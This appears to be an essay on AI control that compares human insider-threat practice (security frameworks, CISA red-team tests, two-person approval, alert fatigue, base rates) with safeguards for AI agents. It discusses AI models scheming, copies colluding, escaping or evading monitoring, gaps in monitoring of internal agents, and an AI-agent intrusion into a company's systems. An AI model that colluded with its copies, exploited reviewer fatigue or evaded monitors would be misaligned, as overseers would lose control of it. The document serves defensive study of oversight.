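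Mistakes in a standard can last a long time. About half the issues in the tax standard were in a section copied from old versions of SP 800-53, which NIST had since updated twice. The researchers tried nine times in three months to tell the tax authority what they had found and received only automated replies. The payment card council was more responsive, and had already decided to correct one of the problems in its next version. Newer editions have since replaced the tax and payment card standards the researchers read, so some of those flaws may be gone. The power grid expert said the findings would go to the groups that revise his standard, but the next edition was years away.

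### Rules written for people

The 2012 insider threat policy defines an insider as "any person with authorized access" to government resources. In June 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned that insider programmes built on this kind of wording might miss AI systems. It gives three examples: a section of the 2017 defence spending law, a Department of Defense instruction, and the manual for contractors who handle classified information, which defines insiders as "personnel". The gap already matters in practice because the American military has put AI models on classified networks.

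Apollo recommends that agencies, at a minimum, test each model adversarially in the circumstances where they plan to use it, monitor it continuously so that they can report and block misconduct, and maintain further safeguards in case it gets past both. Apollo also wants the government to decide in advance which behaviours would disqualify a model from access, and how agencies should contain the model and review the case. It acknowledges that a model that misbehaves in laboratory tests may not do so in real use.

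If Congress or the White House changed "any person" to "any person or AI system" throughout the 2012 documents, only some of the measures would fit. The parts about monitoring networks and recording levels of access would work almost unchanged. But agencies must also consider polygraph results, foreign travel and financial disclosures, and get a signed form acknowledging surveillance, and these requirements don't suit a model. The executive order also bars insider programmes from trying to deter employees from making disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, whereas Apollo lists whistleblowing by an AI model among the behaviours that might amount to a leak.

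The objection is stronger against a simple change of wording than against the three measures Apollo designed for AI. But Apollo also suggests adapting several practices meant for people. Its list of disqualifying behaviours is a plausible counterpart to the guidelines officials use when granting clearances. It offers no counterpart to another of these practices, engaging with an employee who seems to be heading towards a harmful act. How far AI systems resemble human insiders is a larger question, but a broader definition would at least make a named official responsible for them.

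NIST treats AI systems as a type of software. Its page *COSAiS Use Cases* says that the security controls in the SP 800-53 catalogue can manage risks to AI "using methods similar to those required for any type of software". NIST plans a set of overlays, which are versions of the catalogue tailored to a particular technology or setting, including one for single AI agents and another for groups of agents working together. The page describes agents as systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision, but does not mention the possibility that an agent might work against its operator.

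These overlays do not yet set any requirements for agents. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, such as credit-scoring systems, in January 2026. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), still listed both overlays for agents as proposals in early December 2026. The most visible recent change was to the project's name, which NIST changed because an executive order in September 2026 told federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Even the finished overlays may be optional for many users, since NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

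In the meantime, organisations have to work out for themselves how to apply the general catalogue to agents, and some controls fit better than others. The least-privilege control, which limits access to what a task requires, covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as the users, so it fits an AI agent well. But AC-5 refers to the duties of "individuals". If one copy of a model writes a change to a company's software and another copy approves it, the company might record two separate roles. It is unclear from the text whether that counts as separation, and Shlegeris's point that the copies may all be scheming is a good reason to think it should not.

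### Accumulated experience or auditable paperwork

Frameworks may be the easiest record of accumulated security experience to obtain. They are often free, and reading them requires no clearance or introduction. By the earlier calculation, a researcher might need dozens of interviews to be reasonably sure of hearing about a practice that one organisation in ten uses. If the practice is in a framework, the researcher can use those interviews for something else. Practitioners also contribute to frameworks, as they did through the American task force's working groups. Although Stevens and colleagues were looking for faults, the 148 issues they found affect at most about an eighth of the 1,239 security controls they read.

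The opposing view is that frameworks record what an auditor can check, such as a matrix of separated duties, whether or not it works. Frameworks can also discourage good security practice. The payment card standard imposed extra checks on companies that had automated monitoring of their wireless networks, so a company could avoid those checks by not installing the monitoring. The power grid expert complained that companies could be fined for problems they had found and reported themselves, which discouraged them from looking.

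Frameworks cover more than paperwork, since NIST's assessors are also supposed to interview people and test systems. But Stevens and colleagues checked only whether the wording of security controls left dangerous gaps. Finding out whether a required practice reduces harm takes a different kind of evidence, so the controls they didn't criticize may still be ineffective. An AI control researcher can reasonably treat a framework as a list of practices that experienced people once thought worth requiring, but should be much more cautious about citing it as proof that any of them works.

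The blanks in SP 800-53 may be its most useful feature for finding undocumented knowledge. NIST left them where it judged that the right answer depends on the organisation, so they show where practitioners have had to use their own judgement. A researcher could take AC-5 to a security manager and ask which duties the company separates, which ones it tried to separate and gave up on, and when one person last had to perform duties that are meant to be separate.

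## What red-team accounts add

A red-team account is the written record of an attack that an organisation arranges to test its safeguards. It differs from a breach report because someone with the authority to do so approved the attack and set its limits, and because the attackers can explain what they did, including the attempts that failed. A breach report may lack that explanation. Microsoft, for example, never found out how hackers obtained its signing key.

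An auditor checks that a required safeguard is in place, while a red team tries to get past it. In 2023, a red team tested a federal organisation that had a system for managing the accounts on its network. An auditor could have recorded that system as present, and it did hamper the red team, but nobody had enrolled some of the most powerful accounts in it, so the team used those.

### Five months inside a federal organisation

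The team in that test came from CISA, which has legal authority to test federal agencies without warning them. In a 2024 advisory, CISA describes about eight months of work at an unnamed large civilian organisation. For the first five months, the team imitated hackers working for a foreign state. It then told the security operations centre what it had been doing, and spent three months helping staff improve their defences.

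Some people at the organisation, whom CISA calls trusted agents, knew about the test. Soon after getting in, the team warned them about the unpatched server it had used. The organisation took more than two weeks to install an available patch and did not investigate the affected machines thoroughly. By the end of the five months, the team had reached some of the organisation's most sensitive systems and had crossed into another organisation's network. The security operations centre had not asked whether any suspicious activity was part of a test, and did not appear to be investigating.

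CISA says the defenders did not detect the team during this period, although several people and pieces of software had each picked up part of the attack. Nobody put the parts together. Security software had caught several of the team's tools, including the first one the team sent, but checking those alerts was not always part of the analysts' daily routine. System administrators in another part of the organisation spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on the network. The security operations centre did not know about their investigation, and the organisation's own incident report left it out.

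Responsibility was just as scattered. The defenders left one kind of traffic unmonitored because they believed their parent organisation was monitoring it. Analysts who wanted to change a detection rule had to work through several IT teams, each in charge of different tools. An auditor reading the organisation's policies could easily have missed both problems.

Many of these explanations came from the final three months, when the red team met the technical staff every week and these conversations helped explain why the defences had failed. CISA withheld details of what it had done so that staff would have to develop their own ways of finding it. A control researcher might learn a lot by interviewing a security team at this stage. The testers' records would show when each warning sign appeared, so the researcher could ask what an analyst thought at that moment, without relying on the analyst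 to remember that there had been a sign.

### A test that the defenders partly detected

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a less one-sided test, which a critical infrastructure organisation requested and which lasted about three months. The team sent fake emails to 13 employees and fooled one of them, but a technical safeguard kept the team out. It eventually got in through an opening probably left over from an earlier security test.

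The organisation's security staff did not know about that opening, but they had reported a related weakness, and the leadership had decided not to prioritise fixing it. Breach reports often omit this sort of internal history, as the Microsoft review did.

CISA thought the opening was dangerous enough to report immediately. The defenders began searching, declared an incident about a week later, and over several weeks removed the red team from all but four machines. The team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders should stop blocking the attack and only report what they saw, so that the test could continue.

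The defenders did well once CISA had told them where to look. Anything the red team achieved after the defenders stood down shows how far an intruder could get if nobody intervened, but it doesn't show that these defenders would have failed to stop one.

### Airport checkpoints and nuclear plants

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, occasionally has someone try to carry a forbidden item through a checkpoint to see whether its staff find it. Kelly said such tests are easy to run because the screeners are looking for something "very specific and finite". Each attempt has a clear result, so the agency can count how often its staff miss a weapon, which it cannot learn from breach reports.

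Shlegeris was surprised to hear about these tests. He had thought of the TSA as an agency that follows set procedures, and would have expected an agency that tests itself this way to be free to choose the procedures that catch the most weapons. If his impression is right, a test might show that a procedure doesn't work even though nobody is free to change it.

In force-on-force exercises at American nuclear power plants, one team plays armed intruders and the plant's guards try to stop them. Such an exercise can't be a complete surprise, because a guard who mistook it for a real attack might shoot someone. The number of attackers a plant must withstand is not public, so someone who reads that a plant passed can't tell how many attackers its guards held off.

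Test conditions are easier to describe at an airport, but a smuggler could learn the odds of success from a published miss rate. In both cases, the organisation that ran the test learns much more than an outsider can.

### Why employers rarely test loyalty

All these tests measure whether staff notice an attack. Employers rarely test whether an employee would betray them. An intelligence agency could have someone pose as a foreign spy and offer a randomly chosen employee money for secrets, but Kelly thought this would be highly unusual.

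One obstacle is that recruiting a source takes skill and a long time, so a convincing imitation would too. Shlegeris added that insiders who sell secrets often work hard to hide their identities and don't usually accept a stranger's offer in a bar. A quick test that takes little skill might therefore miss a real traitor.

Investigators also need grounds for suspecting a particular person before they run a sting, and they have to avoid entrapment, which means inducing someone to do something they weren't already inclined to do. Kelly was talking about government investigators, and the law may treat private employers differently. But a company would still have to consider how its staff would feel if they found out. Kelly said being the target of such a test would leave a bad taste in his mouth.

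Employers routinely run phishing tests, in which they send their own staff fake scam emails. The tests are cheap, they can go to everyone, and an employee who fails may only have to take a short online course. But they test attention, and someone who spots every fake email might still be selling secrets. So red-team accounts contain a lot about careless insiders and very little about disloyal ones, who more closely resemble the AI systems that control researchers worry about.

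Kelly pointed out that an AI model has no constitutional rights, so these legal limits do not protect it. Outsiders can also test the safeguards around a model. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that researchers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

### When the tester and the target disagree

CISA wrote both of its advisories in coordination with the organisations it had tested, so any disagreements stayed private. A test of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, led to a public argument in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' business software. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got into some systems but disputed how much the access mattered.

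The table shows the two positions, as reported in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) and *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the agents reach? | Salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages | A "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, but no source code, model weights or users' conversations |
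| How hard was it? | The agents needed less than 12 hours | Cathedral had already spent several days failing to breach Anthropic's software directly |
| Did Cathedral behave properly? | It accessed as little data as possible | It did not disclose all its testing, which broke the rules of Anthropic's programme for outside testers |
| How much does it matter? | Every American company should treat it as a wake-up call | Cathedral overstated the consequences for national security |

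Most of these statements are compatible. The agents could have read salary data without getting near the model weights, and they could have succeeded within 12 hours after days of failure elsewhere. The claims about Cathedral's behaviour are also compatible, because Cathedral was defending how much data it accessed, while Anthropic was complaining about how much Cathedral disclosed.

Both sides accept that outsiders got into some of Anthropic's business systems, so a reader can start there. Admissions are also useful. For example, Anthropic said its monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, which suggests that other activity went unflagged.

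The complaint about disclosure matters because, if Anthropic is right about the earlier attempts, a reader who hears only about the 12 hours will think the company was easier to breach than it was.

It is harder to judge how serious the intrusion was, because that depends on what a hostile intruder could have done next with the same access. Anthropic can describe what Cathedral reached, but Cathedral says it kept its own access to a minimum, so its test may not show how much further a less restrained attacker might have gone.

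Both companies also had something to gain. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. In late October, Cathedral's report was still a draft and neither side had named the suppliers whose software was at fault, so outsiders could do little to check the details.

### What a successful or failed attack proves

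One successful attack is enough to show that a defence failed against a particular attacker under stated conditions. CISA's first test proves that a federal organisation's security team could overlook an intruder for five months, but it doesn't show how many other agencies would have done the same.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. In CISA's second test, the team never found a way into the network that contained the organisation's industrial equipment. There may have been no way in, or a different team or more time might have uncovered one. Testers don't always know why an attack stalled. CISA's team had hoped that administrators would carry some compromised computers into other sensitive networks, but it eventually lost contact with those machines and could only guess what had happened.

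Repeated tests can put a limit on how often a defence fails, but the limit is looser than people might expect. Suppose testers carry a hidden knife through an airport checkpoint 20 times and the screeners find it every time. Screeners who miss 14% of knives would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 20, since 0.86^20 is roughly 0.05. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, the testers would need about 300 attempts without a miss. An airport could run that many tests, but nobody will stage 300 mock attacks on a nuclear plant.

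Even 300 attempts would only cover knives hidden in the ways the testers had thought of. A test also provides no evidence about a defence that nobody attacked. Anthropic's statement that Cathedral did not reach its model weights is reassuring about that incident, but unless Cathedral seriously tried to get them, it is not evidence that the weights are well protected.

Frequent testing can also teach defenders to recognise their usual testers' methods. Staff at the federal organisation were used to catching internal red teams that worked in particular ways. CISA's team used different methods and avoided nearly all of their detection rules. An accurate account of the earlier tests could still have given managers false confidence that their staff would detect an unfamiliar attacker.

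## Established practices that control proposals are said to miss

Some practitioners, including the enterprise IT commenter quoted earlier, think AI control researchers have overlooked things that security departments do every day. Another commenter was blunter and attributed the whole comparison of insiders and outsiders to a lack of exposure to IT work.

Complaints like these are easy to make, because no proposal can mention everything a security department does. A control proposal misses a practice only if all of the following are true:

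- The practice is established, meaning that several organisations use it routinely.
- The proposal needs it, because it faces the problem that the practice addresses and has no other answer.
- The proposal leaves it out without giving a reason.

A proposal has good reason to leave out some established practices, such as polygraph tests. A technical paper can also leave staffing to the company that adopts its ideas, as long as it says so. An established practice may be ineffective, but showing that requires separate evidence.

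### What an IT company and a defence organisation had in common

Grosse, Schneider and Millett (2021) provide a good list of candidate practices. They drew on discussions at the US National Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience, including a panel in July 2019, and compared one large global IT company with one large security organisation in the Department of Defense. The two organisations differ in their budgets, how much a successful attack would harm them and how many restrictions their staff will accept. The organisations had not previously discussed their methods with each other, yet those methods were strikingly similar.

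According to the article, insiders can always get round hardware and software safeguards by abusing the access their jobs give them, so an organisation also needs people who follow procedures and watch each other. People make more mistakes than computers and are easier to distract, but they can respond sensibly to situations nobody planned for.

An organisation first has to work out how much damage someone in each role could do. Phil Venables, a security executive then at Goldman Sachs, argued that no single role should allow more damage than the organisation is willing to risk. The organisation can then decide which actions to prevent and which to record to hold people accountable later. Accountability is enough only if somebody would notice the misuse in time and could repair the damage, so the organisation should prevent any action that could cause an immediate catastrophe.

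Sensitive work often requires more than one person, and the article describes five ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | How it works | Drawback the article names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-person integrity | One person watches while another does the work | It doubles the cost of the work and can put staff off |
| Pilot and co-pilot, or pair programming | Two people do the work together and swap roles from time to time | It costs more, and can be hard on members of marginalised groups |
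| Maker and checker | One person prepares a transaction and another approves it | With several checkers, approval can become a rubber stamp |
| Poll-watching, as at American polling stations | Different people carry out successive steps, while uninvolved observers check all or some of them | None specific to it |
| Independent collaborators | People who are too separate to collude, but who understand the work equally well, do it together | None specific to it |

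Organisations can choose independent collaborators at random, so an outsider looking for an accomplice can't tell in advance whom to approach. All five arrangements rely on a large share of the participants being honest and acting independently. Corrupting three people should then be about three times as hard as corrupting one.

Managers have to accept that these measures slow work, increase spending and lower morale. They can contribute to good employees leaving, though they are usually a secondary reason. Some employees welcome monitoring because it catches their mistakes and can clear them of a false accusation. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for these measures, since insider attacks rarely become public.

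The article names neither organisation and gives no figures on how often any arrangement fails. It also relies on discussions, and a manager may be the last to learn that approvals have become a formality.

Control researchers have already considered the general idea of dividing responsibility for sensitive work among several people. Shlegeris discusses both sign-off by several engineers and checks by randomly chosen colleagues. Security specialists are also writing such rules for AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for withstanding attacks by the most capable foreign governments. Two people would have to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, and two would have to be present in the most secure areas. The draft also reproduces NIST's advice to consider rotating the approvers, which makes collusion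 harder. It thanks both Grosse and Venables for their contributions, so some of this experience has already reached the AI industry.

The choice between the arrangements is easier to overlook. A proposal in which a human approves an AI system's riskier actions uses maker and checker, and should explain how it will keep the human from approving actions without properly checking them. It should also consider approval's other effects. A commenter on Shlegeris's post, dan smith 2, argued that asking for a colleague's sign-off works partly because it slows people down and makes them want to get things right in front of their group. If so, a company that speeds up approval to suit its AI systems may lose part of the benefit.

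### Who controls the logs and the rules

The enterprise IT commenter gave a more specific example of how a large company should divide access. Ideally, administrators who can reach most of the company's systems cannot reach the ones that log their actions or grant access to other systems. A separate team runs the logging and access systems, has no access to anything else, and carries out the security staff's decisions. The security staff may be able to read the company's systems but have to ask IT to change them.

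This practice is established, at least as an ideal. NIST's commentary on separation of duties recommends something similar, and Grosse, Schneider and Millett say that logs must resist tampering for the fear of getting caught to deter anyone. They want the same protection for backups, because an attacker who has altered a backup may regain access when the organisation restores it. But the commenter wrote "ideally" and "might", so it is unclear how many companies do this.

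Control proposals also need the practice, because most ways of catching a misbehaving AI system depend on an accurate record of its actions. An AI system that helps run a company's infrastructure may work on the systems that keep that record.

It is harder to tell whether control proposals omit this practice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) pieced together a typical AI company's safeguards from company publications, regulations and control research. These sources described access limits and monitoring in some detail but did not identify who writes and updates the rules that the safeguards enforce. In the commenter's example, security staff do that job. Reviewers look at one change at a time, so if nobody owns the rules, nobody may notice that many small exceptions have added up to a much looser policy.

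Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have given someone this job without saying so. Outsiders would find this hard to check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that independent evaluators could inspect which systems a company's agents can reach and whether the logs still record what the agents do. It warns that developers may withhold these details even from evaluators who work on their premises, because the details are themselves sensitive.

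### Replacing administrators with automation

Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, had legitimate control of the network and denied others control of parts of it. Apollo Research cites him as an example of a human insider. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving fewer people unlimited access. Grosse, Schneider and Millett report that at least one global IT company has automated its data centres so that most operations no longer need anyone with that access.

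*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a Google scheme of this kind and presents it as a defence against both typing errors and malicious insiders. Every change to a live system must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand or go through an emergency route that leaves a record. Staff who need access use a "safe proxy", an interface of the kind Shlegeris admired, which runs only a fixed set of commands. According to Google, they must also give a business reason and get approval from another authorised person. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a similar safeguard, which requires software to meet set standards before it can access users' data. This makes it harder for an employee acting alone to get the data by writing a program to fetch it.

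The scheme is expensive. Google says it requires extensive automation, new interfaces that are safe to use, and an approval system that can withstand failures. A company with a few hundred staff may not be able to afford this, so the evidence that constrained automation is an established practice comes mainly from very large companies.

Shlegeris clearly hasn't missed this practice. He predicts that AI systems will need an employee's access, which is a reason not to rely on the practice alone. The prediction is open to dispute, but a proposal that includes it does at least explain its choice.

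The draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives some support to his complaint that security staff are not preparing enough for AI insiders. It calls misaligned models "a distinct form of insider threat" but contains no measures specific to them, although security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. The writers expect defences against foreign governments to provide much of the protection needed against misaligned models, and say later versions will probably address these models more directly.

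### A separate team to look for insiders

Kelly recommended making an insider threat team at least slightly independent of the security department. He compared it to a company's audit committee, which stays separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The security department vets new employees, so every insider the team catches may be evidence that the department made a mistake.

Shlegeris suggested another reason for separation: staff constantly press for more access to work faster. By his account, Edward Snowden obtained colleagues' passwords by saying he needed them for his job. Kelly wouldn't discuss the facts of the case, but said a shared password would no longer be enough because every classified network now requires a further proof of identity.

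A dedicated insider threat team is an established practice. Grosse, Schneider and Millett say that government and intelligence organisations typically have a small, closely supervised group that combines HR records with technical warning signs, and that an American financial industry association recommends one. There is less evidence that these teams are usually independent, since Kelly called independence "a good idea" but did not say how many agencies practise it. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues expect an insider threat programme to coordinate security, legal and HR staff, but in the entry on the programme they do not say whether the team should be separate from the security department.

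An AI company has similar conflicts of interest. Engineers who use AI agents benefit from giving them more access, and whoever built the monitoring has a stake in believing that it works. A company's safety plan therefore needs to set out reporting lines, although a paper about a monitoring technique can reasonably leave them to the company. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published plans name an authority who can widen the use of an AI system before a full audit, but no one with the authority to narrow it.

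### Joiners and leavers

Employees are more likely to steal information when they are preparing to leave, and new employees take time to absorb an organisation's culture. Grosse, Schneider and Millett therefore recommend paying extra attention to both groups. They also advise planning for emergencies, such as a natural disaster or the outbreak of war, in which trustworthy people have to behave unusually. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues similarly calls for new checks when human staff move to more sensitive roles, and for restrictions on the most trusted staff after they leave.

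A new model is the nearest equivalent of a new employee. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a company can replace a model overnight while its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. This mismatch is most likely when staff get the new model before the company has finished testing it. A control proposal is incomplete if it covers how well its safeguards work with one model but not what to recheck when the model changes.

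It is much less clear whether a model about to be retired resembles an employee who has resigned. A simpler problem is that a departing employee may leave behind AI agents that still have access, and somebody has to take responsibility for them or switch them off.

### Plans for after a failure

Organisations plan how to keep working, restore what they have lost and manage the crisis after a ransomware attack or hurricane. In his conversation with Shlegeris, Kelly wondered what plans would exist for losing control of an AI system. He noted that some of this planning happens outside the security department, so a researcher who interviews only security staff may not hear about it.

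Shlegeris replied that he had written about what a company should do if it catches an AI system misbehaving, and had discussed how to hunt for one that escapes. Control research has therefore not missed the practice altogether. He also described a difficulty that ordinary plans may not cover. An employer that suspects someone can quietly take away that person's access. As he recalled, the FBI moved Robert Hanssen, an agent who spied for Moscow, to a job without sensitive information before arresting him. But a company that suspects one copy of a model has reason to suspect all the copies, and it can't easily stop using them all at once.

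Shlegeris thought this might resemble finding that a large part of an organisation is compromised, which national security agencies may have experienced. Kelly said he couldn't say. Control researchers could ask other practitioners, especially anyone who has had to keep an office running while most of its staff were under suspicion.

Company plans seem to have a larger gap than the research does. Carlucci and colleagues could not find a named person or team with the authority to pause or restrict an AI system, or one responsible for reporting incidents. They also warn that if the decision is slow, an order to stop a system can come after the harm has happened. Companies are better off deciding before an emergency who can give that order.

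### How much reviewers can notice

Many safeguards depend on a person who reads an alert and decides whether it matters. Someone who sees repeated false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Managers in government and business told Grosse, Schneider and Millett that staff can avoid this burnout by spending no more than about a third of their time on monitoring. The figure comes from informal conversations, and nobody seems to have tested it against other proportions.

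Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when malicious insiders are rare. Suppose a company watches 100,000 people, 100 of whom are malicious insiders. If its monitor flags 99% of the insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 99 insiders and 999 other people.

| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People watched | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
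| People flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are real. Catching every insider would barely change this, since 100 alerts out of 1,099 would then be real. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, because about half of the alerts would then be real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about intrusion detection software and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in its performance. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the problem among the main causes of alert fatigue.

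If 1,098 alerts arrived every day and each took ten minutes to check, the company would need 183 hours of review a day. That is 23 people working eight hours each, or 69 people if they spend only a third of their time on it, as the managers advise. With 69 reviewers, the company would have to train three times as many people and trust them all with sensitive information about their colleagues. The cost would not triple, because the reviewers would do other work for the rest of the day.

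Having fewer malicious insiders would hardly reduce the work. If only one of the 100,000 people were malicious, the monitor would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. Likewise, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms across the roughly one million AI agent tasks that Google DeepMind monitored.

### What the false alarms are

Analysts in real security operations centres often have to check large numbers of false alarms. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres, most of them in the United Kingdom. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of his centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 18 thought a human had to be involved in the first analysis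 of a possible attack.

Analysts called many of these alarms benign triggers, because the tool had correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate explanation. One centre kept getting alarms about old versions of Java that were vulnerable but that its customers had decided to keep. Other alarms came from crude rules. One customer sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm about an attack. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because a real attack might use the same words.

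Better detection software won't necessarily remove benign triggers, because analysts lack information about the organisation. At one centre, analysts investigated a surge of strange traffic and eventually learned someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. The network team, who sat next to them, didn't know about it either. Analysts who worked for outside customers also tended to report anything doubtful for fear of seeming incompetent.

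An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suspect that people were using the term in different ways. In the Alahmadi study, senior managers chose or invited the participants, so they were not a random sample, and the 99% figure was one analyst's estimate.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of an American supercomputing institute between 2018 and 2022. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. Only 0.01% were connected to successful attacks, and even that overstates how common such attacks were, because one break-in could set off many alerts.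 An intrusion in November 2021, for example, produced about 1,100.

Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period did not appear in the network alerts at all, so reducing the number of alerts would not have exposed them. Yang and colleagues had no access to alerts from other tools, some of which might have caught these four. The institute also lets researchers connect from all over the world, so a bank would probably see a different mixture of alerts.

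Ignoring an alert can be very costly. Before thieves stole Target's customer data in 2013, a new $1.6 million detection tool flagged their software. A team in Bangalore passed the alert to the company's security operations centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say turning it off was not unusual, because most centres don't trust their tools enough to let them take actions that could disrupt the business.

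Reviewers may also be right without being able to say why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 staff of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The staff judged 83% of the cases correctly but could seldom give a correct justification. A company can't easily check a decision without a sound reason, or use it to teach new reviewers.

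### Whether control proposals neglect attention

Tired reviewers are under pressure to make the alerts stop, and they can do this by writing exceptions to the rules that cause false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist. Carlucci and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen at an AI company. Permissions loosen, someone removes rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers have to check more and more AI-written code with the same amount of attention. Each decision seems sensible, but the safeguards all weaken together because they are under the same pressure. This account is based on public documents and is not evidence that this has happened at any company.

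Control proposals do consider the burden of human review. The safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public sources include automatic filters, and people examine only a minority of cases in depth. But limiting the number of cases doesn't show how well a reviewer will judge the last case of the day, or how they will treat a real alarm after a month of only false ones.

Managing reviewers' attention is therefore the most convincing example of a practice that control proposals may be missing. Practitioners in very different organisations limit reviewers' workload or worry about it, and any proposal that relies on human judgement faces the same problem. A proposal that assumes its reviewers are equally alert all day should give evidence for that. Otherwise it should state how many alerts each reviewer will see, how many are likely to be real, and what other work the reviewer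 will do that day.

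## Testing whether an established practice works

Practitioners' worries about tired reviewers don't show that limiting reviewers' hours helps. The managers who recommended capping those hours at a third of the week may be right, or they may be repeating a figure that sounds sensible.

Validating a practice means finding out whether staff carry it out as described, whether many organisations use it, and whether it reduces harm. These questions are easy to confuse. For example, most banks may require two people to approve a large payment, but the second person may approve everything without reading it.

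| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do staff carry it out as described? | Fieldwork, system records, unannounced tests | A written policy |
| Is it common? | A survey of organisations chosen at random | A dozen interviews, or a framework that requires it |
| Does it reduce harm? | A randomised trial, or a comparison of similar organisations with and without it | Testimony from people who use it, or a pile of breach reports |

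An analyst can say whether colleagues follow a rule, but can't see the attacks it prevented. Even a survey of a thousand companies could show only how common the rule is, not whether it works.

### The argument from experience

People who trust an untested practice usually appeal to experience. Their argument goes like this:

1. Practitioners have used the practice for years.
2. Practitioners drop practices that don't work.
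3. So a practice that has lasted for years probably works.

Interviews and old editions of frameworks can establish the first premise. The second premise is true of some kinds of work. A network engineer whose change cuts off the company's email hears about it within minutes and doesn't make the same change again. Security staff who guard against insiders get much less feedback, because serious attacks are rare and many go unnoticed.

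Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a serious insider attack, and a certain safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would then raise the company's chance of going ten years without an attack from 60% to 78%. A decade without an attack is therefore only 1.3 times as likely with the safeguard, so a manager who has had one has learned little about whether the safeguard works. By the usual statistical standard, a researcher would have to follow about 900 companies with the safeguard and 900 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even that number assumes that the companies notice every attack, and CERT's cases show that insider fraud can go unnoticed for years.

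Companies also drop practices for reasons unrelated to whether they work. Microsoft's outage gave it an obvious reason to stop replacing its signing keys, but nobody could have pointed to a theft that replacing them had prevented. A useless safeguard that never causes an outage may last much longer. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) describes a similar imbalance, in which it is easy to convince decision-makers that adding a security control will make them safer but hard to show them that removing one won't do any harm.

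The argument from experience is stronger for a practice that gives its users regular feedback. People who approve each other's payments catch typing errors every week, so they would notice if approval didn't catch any, but they would still have little idea whether it stops a determined thief. Martin and Mercer admit that much of personnel security has little empirical basis, which is about what one would expect if the second premise were weak.

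### Why safeguards are hard to argue out

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks security practices are hard to test only partly because attacks are rare. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016), he argues that no observation could refute the claim that a particular safeguard is necessary.

To say that a safeguard is necessary is to say that every system that will never suffer a break-in has it. Refuting this would take an example of a system that lacks the safeguard and will never suffer a break-in. Nobody can produce one, because a system that has been safe so far may be broken into tomorrow. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but anyone who thinks strong passwords are necessary can reply that he has been lucky so far.

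Practitioners more often make the weaker claim that a safeguard improves security. If the people who use it suffer less harm, that supports the claim. If they do no better than anyone else, a defender of the safeguard can still reply in several ways. The safeguard may help only in a rare event, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. The sample may also be too small, since an attack that hits one user in a million each year would take millions of users and several years to study. Each reply is sometimes correct, so it is hard to know when to stop accepting them.

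As a result, a newly discovered attack can justify adding a safeguard but no discovery can justify removing one, so advice piles up until nobody can follow it all. Someone with 100 accounts who followed the usual rules for strong, unique passwords would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi. Users then have to ignore some of the advice, without evidence about which parts matter least.

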